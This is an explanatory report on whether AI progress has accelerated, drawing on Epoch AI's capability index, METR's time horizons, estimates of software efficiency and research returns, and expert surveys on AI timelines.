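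A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early data, compared its predictions with the scores of models from the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It ranked the curves by root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss, and chose the one with the smallest. Epoch AI also tried other prediction periods and four ways of selecting and weighting the data, and its main conclusions held.

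Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, separating reasoning models from non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level than non-reasoning models and then improved two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no change in its rate of progress, and a single straight line predicted it best. This may be because WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a kind of work that developers haven't focused on recently. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

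The acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work. The three measures that sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. This makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for those that work. Skills such as negotiating or writing a good novel are much harder to check, and may have improved at the old pace.

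The three results also aren't fully independent, because the ECI and the mathematics index both use FrontierMath. And Epoch AI already knew about the rise of reasoning models when it chose its curves. This gave the reasoning split an advantage over the piecewise line, where the date of any change was estimated from the data alone.

### How much faster?

In an earlier analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI looked only at the models that had set a new ECI record. It found that two joined straight lines fitted these records better than one. The record rose by 8.3 points per year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points per year afterwards, about 90 percent faster.

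This estimate is rough because it relies on only 17 records. The 90 percent interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the two-line model scored better than the single line in 80 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the size of the penalty for its extra complexity.

The best date for the break is five months before the first reasoning models, probably because this analysis required the two lines to meet. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, as in its April study. The record rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for the others. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points higher. Extended backwards, it meets the other line in about February 2024. So a sudden jump in September,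 followed by faster growth, could look like a gradual change that began in the spring.

METR's data also show faster growth. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a new version of its tasks and calculated doubling times for three periods.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6-fold |
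| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The periods overlap, so growth before 2023 must have been slower than the first row suggests. The last row is the least certain because it covers only about two years.

In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but hardly changed the trend. With an 89-day doubling time, horizons double about eight times in two years. A 20 percent cut at the end of that period removes a third of a doubling, which would raise the doubling time to about 93 days.

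The two measures agree fairly well. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 8.3 points a year would mean a doubling every seven months, and 15.5 points a year would mean one about every four months. The doubling times in METR's first two rows are 6.4 and 4.3 months.

The size of the acceleration is less clear. When Epoch AI applied its method of joined lines to an earlier version of METR's data, it found that growth had sped up by only 40 percent, starting in October 2024.

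### One step up or continuing acceleration

A forecast depends a lot on whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. If the record score is 150 and rises by 14 points a year, it reaches 192 after three years. If the yearly gain instead grows by half each year, from 14 to 21 to 31.5 points, the record reaches about 217.

The April study couldn't settle this. The reasoning split did best across the three measures that accelerated, but several curves with continuing acceleration also did well on each measure individually.

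The ECI records since then fit a single increase in the rate of progress better than continued acceleration. They rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If progress had still been speeding up, the second rate should have been clearly higher.

No model beat Claude Fable 5 over the next three months, which by late August could have looked like a slowdown. Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 167. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to data ending with Claude Fable 5, had predicted about 165 for a new record in early September, with a 90 percent interval of 162 to 171. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the record rose by about 16 points a year, slightly faster than before but well within the range expected from a linear trend.

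An individual company's models can improve faster without the record rising faster. Anthropic's models recently improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's own index, as mentioned in the first section. Epoch AI's scores show a similar increase, from about 11 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November to about 23 points a year between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. But Claude Opus 4.5 was three points behind the record when it came out, so part of the later gain was Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

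METR's time horizons can't show whether growth has sped up again in 2026, because the strongest models have become too good for its tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, so estimating it requires tasks that the model often fails. If a model solves 85 percent of the longest tasks, its horizon must be longer than any of them, and the estimate depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the data.

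This problem was already visible in 2025. Epoch AI's copy of METR's earlier data gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set to include 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. Soon afterwards, METR (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR added the model in May 2026, and it is the last one on METR's chart.

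### Does acceleration depend on the scale?

Whether growth looks steady or accelerating can depend on the scale, as the first section showed with linear and logarithmic charts. This is also true of the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in proportion to their capability score, so when the score grows steadily, the time horizon in hours grows exponentially.

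Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. More precisely, equal gains multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, that factor is about eight for every 10 points. One 10-point gain could raise a model's success rate from 11 to 50 percent, and the next from 50 to 89 percent. Whether those gains are equally valuable depends on the use. A company that needs its AI system to be right almost every time might not find the model useful at either 50 or 89 percent.

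Time in minutes isn't an even scale of difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each of METR's tasks from how often AI systems solved it. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time humans take, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

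This matters for METR's doubling times because the models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes mostly date from 2023 and 2024, when two of the three periods begin. Nguyen and Fithian's method substantially changes these models' horizons. But they also estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes, and the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's original horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of growing ability than of growing task length.

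The choice of scale matters most for claims of gradual acceleration. If a score grows as the square of time, its square root grows at a constant rate, so whether progress sped up depends on which scale is used. A sudden change is harder to attribute to the choice of scale. If the speed of progress jumps from 6 to 14 points a year on a particular day, converting the scores to another smooth scale multiplies the speeds just before and just after that day by the same factor, so the ratio between them is still 14 to 6.

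The ECI includes too few models to show exactly when the pace of progress changed, so a smooth curve could still look like a break. But the jump in level when reasoning models moved ahead would appear on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7, while the best non-reasoning model released that month, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2.

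The size of the speed-up since then does depend on the scale. If points above 150 are easier to gain than points below it, the true speed-up is smaller than the ECI suggests.

### How quickly methods improve

Capability can rise because developers use more computing power or because they find better methods. Software efficiency measures the effect of better methods by how much less computing power is needed each year to train a model to a given level of performance. If it triples each year, a model that needed 900 chips last year would need 300 this year for the same training time.

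Estimates vary widely:

- About 3 times a year, according to a 2024 paper by Ho and several co-authors. It used language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well they predicted text.
- About 6 times a year, according to Ho and colleagues in December 2025. They used the capability scale behind the ECI and considered the result broadly consistent with earlier work.
- Between 16 and 60 times a year, according to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. This estimate also dates from December 2025 and compares the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power.

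These numbers measure different things, so they don't show that efficiency has been improving faster over time. The oldest estimate mostly covers the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Later stages have since become much more important, and benchmark scores include the gains from them. Developers can also copy others' methods or train a small model on the answers of a larger one. This can greatly lower the cost of catching up with the best models without lowering the cost of surpassing them as much.

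The choice of models also matters. The table compares three pairs with similar ECI scores, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training computing power.

| Earlier model | Later model | Computing power (10²⁴ operations) | Change per year (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Qwen2-72B, June 2024 | 21 to 3.0 | Falls 4.8-fold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 27 to 3.4 | Falls 55-fold |
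| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 4.0 to 4.9 | Rises 1.5-fold |

The first two pairs show similar total falls, about sevenfold and eightfold. But the second fall took only six months, so its yearly rate is more than ten times as high. DeepSeek may have known most of the methods it needed long before December 2024, in which case the rate reflects when it released a model more than how quickly methods improved. In the third pair, the later model needed slightly more computing power than the earlier one.

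The estimates of computing power are uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 to 44, which would put the first rate anywhere from 2.2-fold to 8.8-fold a year.

All of these figures leave out the computing power a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models use much more of it because they write out many steps before each answer. If a new model takes a tenth as much computing power to train but ten times as much to answer each question, its training efficiency has improved tenfold, yet a company that runs it millions of times a day may pay more.

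## How much research effort each step of progress takes

Software efficiency may have tripled every year, but that figure doesn't measure how much work the improvement took. If developers had to double their research staff every year to keep up the pace, progress would slow as soon as hiring slowed. Economists check for this by dividing the rate of progress by the research effort, a ratio they call research productivity.

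Suppose ten engineers make a battery 20 percent better every year, and a decade later the same yearly improvement takes 40 engineers. Batteries are improving as fast as before, but research productivity has fallen by three-quarters.

### Chips, crops and the whole economy

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report falling research productivity everywhere they looked. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

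A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk accepts these figures but not the usual explanation for them. It also cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that yields of major US crops grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort grew 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the US economy, they found that research effort has grown 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has slowed.

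Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "researchers" in these figures by dividing research spending by a scientist's wage, as Clancy explains in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the debate for the OECD. An industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, even if it spends half the money on equipment and employs only 500 scientists.

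That would be a better measure of effort in AI than a count of papers or authors, because it includes companies' spending on computing power. It would still understate the growth in experiments, since computing power has become much cheaper relative to wages.

### Harder to find, or harder to sell?

Clancy finds that economists largely agree about the data but disagree about how to interpret them. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. As yields grew, that constant gain became a smaller percentage increase, falling from 1.5 percent a year to about 1 percent. By Bloom and colleagues' test, research productivity fell. Their critics reply that the same effort produced the same number of extra bushels, so raising yields did not get harder.

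Another objection is that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology. Breeding faster horses may have become harder every year, but people invented cars instead. Bloom and colleagues partly answer this with data on years of life saved, which include the gains from each new kind of medicine. Here too, each gain took more clinical trials and more papers than the last.

The Asterisk essay argues that good ideas are as common as ever but markets have become worse at putting them to use. If farmers don't buy a better seed, for example, average yields stay flat and the research looks unproductive. The essay relies on a 2025 study by Fort and colleagues, who linked US companies to their patents. The average company's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by about 50 percent since 1977, although the data are too noisy to be sure it rose at all. The number of breakthrough patents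 per research dollar has tripled. These are patents whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

Patent counts have some of the same weaknesses as paper counts, because a change in the law can increase the number of patents without any change in the research. The argument about markets is also weaker for chips than for seeds. Neither the density of the best chip nor an AI model's benchmark score depends on how many people buy the product. So even if Fort and colleagues are right about the economy, AI research could still be getting harder.

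### A formula for research progress

Economists often describe the link between effort and progress with a formula that goes back to Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

- A is the level of technology, such as software efficiency, and dA/dt is how much it rises per year.
- R is research effort.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. If λ is 0.5, it gives only 1.4 times the speed.
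- β (beta) measures how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as technology improves. If β is 0, constant effort produces constant percentage growth.

A value of λ below 1 can mean that researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this "stepping on toes".

Dividing both sides of the formula by A gives the growth rate of technology, g_A:

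g_A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln R

Now suppose that technology and effort both grow at constant rates, g_A and g_R. The left side then stays constant, so the changes on the right must cancel out. Each year, β ln A rises by β × g_A and λ ln R rises by λ × g_R. These must be equal, which gives the long-run result:

g_A = r × g_R, where r = λ ÷ β

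The returns to research effort, r, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If r is 2 and effort grows by 10 percent a year, technology grows by about 20 percent a year.

According to this formula, steady growth in effort produces steady growth in technology and no acceleration. A single doubling of effort speeds up progress at first, but each gain then gets harder and the growth rate gradually returns to its earlier level. Only a lasting rise in the growth rate of effort produces a lasting rise in the growth rate of technology. If the number of AI papers tracked research effort, the rise in its growth rate from about 4.5 to 12.9 percent a year that Elsevier reported in 2018 would eventually have almost tripled the rate of AI progress.

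Research productivity can fall at very different values of r. Chip density grew by about 0.35 a year in logarithms and research effort by about 0.067, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 5. The same calculation for crops gives only 0.2 to 0.3. Research got harder in both fields, but each doubling of effort produced far more progress in chips than in crops.

### Estimates for software

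*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares the shortcut of dividing one growth rate by another with more careful methods.

They had the best data for Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Tests per day grew 23 percent a year and the program's efficiency grew 55 percent, so the shortcut gives an r of about 2.4. Fitting the whole formula to the data gives 0.83. The shortcut works best when growth is steady or λ is large, and λ for Stockfish was only about 0.4.

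For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had little data beyond an average rate of improvement. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | r from the shortcut | r from the fuller method (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
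| Logic-puzzle solvers (SAT), 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

These intervals are wide, and they still leave out the largest uncertainty, which is whether the number of authors was the right measure of effort.

The effort measure is a problem even with plenty of data. Erdil and colleagues re-examined Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy and got an r of about 0.25, close to the original 0.32. But the number of researchers and the level of productivity had risen almost in step since 1948, which makes it very hard to separate their effects. For estimating λ and β separately, the 67 yearly observations held only about as much information as three independent ones. The data couldn't even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference. Few people believe that,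 but their reasons have to come from outside these data.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* examines team sizes and reference lists in 5,186 papers from 12 long-running AI journals and conferences and in 1,422 well-cited preprints, all from 2023 or earlier. If researchers must master more existing knowledge before they can add to it, they should work in larger teams and cite more papers. Team sizes and reference lists both grew, and they grew faster among the preprints.

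One commenter said that academic norms could explain both trends. Universities now expect graduate students to publish more, and adding one another as co-authors is an easy way to do so. Expectations about how many references a paper should have may also have changed. The post's author conceded that the original wording was too strong, and called the results a small addition to other evidence that research is getting harder. Teams have also grown in patenting, where academic norms matter less.

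The commenter's explanation fits Brand's finding that researchers had their names on more papers while output per person stayed nearly flat. The commenter also proposed comparing the growth in papers with the growth in researchers, which measures how hard it is to write a paper rather than to find an idea. The commenter expected papers to have grown faster, which would make ideas look easier to find. In the hospital example from the first section, the department doubled its papers per researcher without finding any more drugs.

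### Why AI seems to need an r of nine

The formula allows a rough test of whether the number of AI papers could measure the effort behind AI progress. Suppose effort grew by 13 percent a year, as Elsevier's count of AI papers did, and software efficiency tripled each year. In logarithms, these rates are 0.12 and 1.10, so r would have to be about 9. That is six times the estimate for computer vision and well above even the figure for chips.

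AI research could be unusually rewarding, but there are other explanations, such as the field being young. If a new field keeps ten researchers and improves its technology from level 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, its growth rate starts at 100 percent while its research effort stays constant, so the shortcut would give an infinite r.

This explanation doesn't fit how AI improved. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the threefold estimate, found that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. If effort grew by 13 percent a year, r was 1.44 and λ was 1, a fast start could have produced that total only if efficiency had risen about 270-fold in the first year and by just 28 percent in the last, and nobody has reported a pattern like that.

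### Papers may understate effort

A count of all AI papers includes work on fuzzy systems, planning and many applications that do little to improve language models. Effort in the part of the field that produced the gains could have grown much faster than the total count.

For their computer vision estimate, Erdil and colleagues counted only authors who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Their growth rates imply that this group grew by about 89 percent a year. If the number of people improving language models grew as quickly, r would need to be only about 1.7.

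Narrow counts tend to overstate growth in research effort because they start from very low numbers. Few people called their work deep learning in 2012, and some of the later authors had probably been working on vision for years. If total effort in computer vision grew by only 13 percent a year, r for vision would be about 7.6 instead of 1.45. The low published estimates therefore depend on how broadly effort is counted, as does the high figure for language models.

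Staff numbers at the leading laboratories are another possible measure of research effort. A hypothetical laboratory that grows from 100 to 1,000 researchers in five years has grown by 58 percent a year, which would put r at 2.4. But headcounts usually include other staff as well as researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used estimates of total staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, so they had to assume that the share of researchers never changed. If a company hires a large sales team after launching a successful product, its headcount overstates the growth in research. Headcounts also leave out the university researchers whose ideas companies use.

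### Computing power as research effort

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Erdil and colleagues give this as an example of an input that a count of researchers misses.

To include it, one has to decide how much it counts relative to people. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, used a standard economic formula:

output = constant × (computing power)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8

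The weights come from US industry statistics. Employee pay makes up about 80 percent of the value that research organisations add, and in a competitive market that share should match how much employees contribute to output.

With these weights, a tenfold increase in computing power raises output by only 58 percent if the number of researchers stays the same. This helps explain why AI papers and patents have doubled only about every ten years over the long run, while computing resources have doubled every two years. Scores on machine learning benchmarks grew faster than papers and patents, doubling roughly every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI has been taking a growing share of the world's computing power. Allowing for this improves their formula's fit to the benchmarks but not to the papers.

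*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If the computing power for experiments grew at the same rate, and the number of researchers grew by 13 percent a year, then total effort grew by about 46 percent a year and the required r falls from 9 to 2.9.

But the weight of 0.2 on computing power comes from research organisations in general, which probably use much less of it than an AI laboratory. With equal weights, r would be 1.4. It would also be unfair to count computing power for language models but not for vision, where experiments grew too. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and the same growth in computing power, the vision estimate would fall from 1.45 to about 1.2.

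Adding the two inputs together also assumes that more of one can make up for less of the other. Whitfill and Wu tested this by looking at how the four laboratories responded as computing power became cheaper relative to staff. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when staff become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power. The two inputs can largely replace each other if the elasticity is above 1, but each is almost useless without the other if it is near zero.

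The estimate was 2.58 with computing power measured directly. On this reading, researchers with few chips could compensate by designing better experiments.

But a larger model also takes more computing power to test. If a laboratory has four times as many chips and its newest model takes four times as much computing power to train, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, their estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make full-size experiments and researchers almost perfect complements.

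Both estimates rest on only 27 yearly observations of companies. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second estimate, because it keeps the number of full-size experiments constant over ten years.

If that assumption is right and only full-size experiments count, computing power can't be the missing effort, because the number of those experiments didn't grow. But computing power could be the missing effort if small experiments are nearly as informative. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which of their two models is correct.

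### Gains that come from scale

The efficiency estimate could also be too high because some of the gain may come from training larger models. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by testing the individual improvements behind it.

They took a small modern language model and removed improvements one at a time, measuring how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements cut the computing power needed by less than half. Together, the tested changes made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate savings had predicted 21.7 times, so some of the improvements must have overlapped. Including other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text and a design called mixture of experts, the total came to about 76-fold, or less than 1 percent of 22,000.

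They then trained models of several sizes. The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a low level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. If this trend holds up to the amounts of computing power used in 2023, transformers would need several hundred times less than LSTMs.

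Another gain that depends on scale came from a better balance between model size and the amount of text the model learns from. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, which was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

When a method's advantage over an older one grows with scale, efficiency can appear to rise without any new ideas. A laboratory that switched to transformers in 2018 and then only trained bigger ones would have beaten LSTMs by a wider margin every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of mixture-of-experts models, trained with ever more computing power, rises by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

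At the small scale, a 76-fold gain over eleven years is only 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, r would need to be 3.2 instead of 9, even if effort grew by just 13 percent a year.

The evidence for this is experimental, but the largest model in the scaling tests had only 29 million parameters. The models of 2023 were so much larger that a small error in the extrapolated trend would make a large difference. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs. The study covers progress only up to 2023, before reasoning models.

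*Algorithmic progress in language models* had considered the possibility that newer methods scale better, and judged the effect negligible because adding it hardly improved the fit to data on past models. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would give, because newer models tend to use both better methods and more computing power, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the experimental result but suggests another reason for it. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scales because they expected budgets to keep growing. If budgets had stayed flat, they might have looked for ways to improve small models and found more. In that case, the 1.5-fold rate at small scales understates what the same effort could have achieved.

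Dependence on scale can also limit what researchers learn from small experiments. A method that looks only slightly better on a small model may be far better on a large one, and a laboratory that can't afford the larger test might drop it. This makes Whitfill and Wu's second model, in which full-size experiments limit progress, somewhat more plausible.

The table shows what r would have to be under different combinations of these assumptions. All the values are calculated from the growth rates above.

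| Measure of research effort | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises 2.1-fold | Efficiency rises 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers (13% a year) | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| AI papers, plus computing power with a weight of 0.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Authors on deep learning for vision (89% a year) | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| The same authors, plus computing power with a weight of 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

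The estimate of 9 is probably wrong, because it divides the progress of language models by the growth of a whole field and ignores computing power. Each of the changes except the switch to 2.1-fold efficiency growth is enough to bring r below 3.3, and several combinations bring it near 1, the value that matters most in forecasts where AI systems take over the research. But the data don't show whether r is above or below 1. Using the narrow count of authors and the small-scale efficiency gains gives an r of about 0.6, while counting all AI papers gives about 3.2 with the same efficiency gains.

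## What researchers and forecasters say about the pace

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers with papers at two machine-learning conferences, ICML and NIPS (now NeurIPS). Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 replied. Among those who answered a question about pace, 67 percent said progress was faster in the second half of their career and 10 percent said it was faster in the first. A table in the same paper gives slightly different figures of 65 and 11 percent, with 24 percent seeing no difference.

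### Faster in the second half of a career

The question was narrower than the paper suggests when it presents this as a belief that machine learning has accelerated. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey with academics from Oxford and Yale, gives the full wording in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest, then said in which half of their time there "the rate of progress in your area" was higher. Someone who had spent six years on speech recognition was comparing the field's progress in the first three years with its progress in the next three.

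Six years was also the median, so a typical answer compared roughly 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. Deep learning was spreading through the field in those years, and many respondents may have been right about their own areas.

But they could have given the same answers even if the field as a whole had not accelerated. Suppose two areas have 100 researchers each and progress equally fast for three years. Then one speeds up, the other slows down by the same amount, and 60 people leave the slower one. If surveyed, 71 percent of the remaining 140 would say that progress was faster in the second half, although the average pace of the two areas never changed. Survey answers could also understate acceleration if people join an area just after a breakthrough and the easy follow-up work is finished in their first few years.

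The phrase "rate of progress" is also ambiguous. If growth has a constant percentage rate, respondents who think in absolute gains would say progress was faster in the second half, while those who think in percentages would say it was the same in both.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the question in 2023. Most respondents again said that progress had been faster in the second half, this time over a median of five years. Progress may have sped up in both periods, or researchers may tend to give this answer whenever they are asked. Answers from a period when AI was stagnating would help distinguish these explanations, but the series began in 2016.

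### What half the effort would have cost

The 2016 survey also has some rare direct evidence on what research effort contributes to AI progress. Respondents estimated how much less progress there would have been if the past decade had differed in one respect. Each person answered three of the five versions of this question, chosen at random.

| Imagined change over the past decade | Median estimate of lost progress | Answers |
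|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 71 |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 64 |
| Half as much work on training datasets | 40% | 71 |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 68 |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |

The losses add up to 210 percent because the inputs overlap. Funding pays for researchers and computers, for example, and researchers produce the algorithms.

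The first row gives a rough value for λ, the exponent in the previous section's formula that measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If half the effort gives 70 percent of the progress, then 0.5^λ = 0.7 and λ is about 0.5, close to the 0.4 that Erdil and colleagues found for the chess program Stockfish. So even if the number of AI papers measured effort perfectly, twice as many papers would mean progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

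This calculation ignores the easy discoveries that a smaller field would still have had left to make. Those discoveries would have reduced the loss, so if respondents were thinking of progress in percentage terms, λ should be somewhat above 0.5. But AI Impacts told respondents to use "progress" as they naturally understood it, so it's hard to know what they were measuring.

The instructions may also have influenced the answers. The question about researcher effort included 50 and 20 percent as example answers, and the median answer was 30 percent, which falls between them. The examples for hardware costs were 75 and 20 percent, and the median was 50.

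When Grace and colleagues repeated these questions in 2023, respondents still thought that progress would have suffered most if computing costs had fallen more slowly. They now ranked researcher effort and progress in algorithms lowest, although algorithms had tied for first in 2016. The differences between the inputs were fairly small, which Grace and colleagues take as evidence against the common claim that cheap computing was the dominant cause of progress. They also found suspiciously many answers of exactly 0 or 100 percent and think that some respondents may have misunderstood the question. The ranking is therefore less reliable than the general finding that researchers see several inputs as important.

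### Dates that moved closer

News reports more often quote the surveys' forecasts of when AI will match people. AI Impacts asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls "high-level machine intelligence". It also asks when machines will be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the years by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50 percent chance of each.

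| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. Respondents had answered the survey 21 months earlier, so their answers reflect none of the progress of 2025 or 2026.

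The forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly changed in the six years to summer 2022, then moved 13 years closer by autumn 2023. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report a 2019 survey that put human-level machine intelligence at 2060, which is consistent with the earlier period of little change. The match is only approximate because many of the questions were reworded for the 2019 survey, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

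Older surveys are harder to compare. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of about 2040 to 2050 from a poll in 2012 and 2013, close to the latest survey's 2042. But the earlier definition only required machines to do most professions as well as a typical person, which should happen sooner than doing every task better than people. The similar dates therefore don't show that researchers' expectations stayed the same.

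A forecast date can move earlier even if progress hasn't accelerated. For example, a researcher in 2022 might think the field has 100 steps left and takes 2.5 a year, so she expects to wait 40 years. A year later she learns that it takes 4 steps a year and always has. Her expected wait falls to about 25 years. It would fall just as far if she kept her estimate of the pace but decided that only about 62 steps were left. A colleague who saw the pace rise exactly as he had expected wouldn't change his date.

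The forecast dates seem to have moved in response to surprises. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and showed many researchers what language models could already do. Between the 2023 survey and the next one, Epoch AI's index most likely began to rise faster and the first reasoning models came out, yet the date moved by only five years. December 2024 may have been too early for respondents to notice these changes.

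Researchers did not become more confident that AI would set off runaway progress, although their estimates of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive changed a great deal. In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technology would improve dramatically faster, perhaps ten times as fast, within two years of its arrival.

### Single tasks and the wording of questions

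Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less than the headline dates. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier forecasts in 2023 and 11 had later ones, and the average change was one year.

The contrast is partly because researchers already expected most of the tasks within ten years, and a task expected in nine years can't move 13 years closer. If its date moves from 2031 to 2030 between the two surveys, the expected wait drops from nine years to seven, or by 22 percent. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence dropped from 38 years to 24, or by 37 percent, which is a larger change but far less than thirteen times as large.

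Forecasts for more distant tasks have shifted more. In 2016, respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals around 2059. In 2023, respondents expected this around 2045, 14 years earlier. Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence shifted by the same amount over that period.

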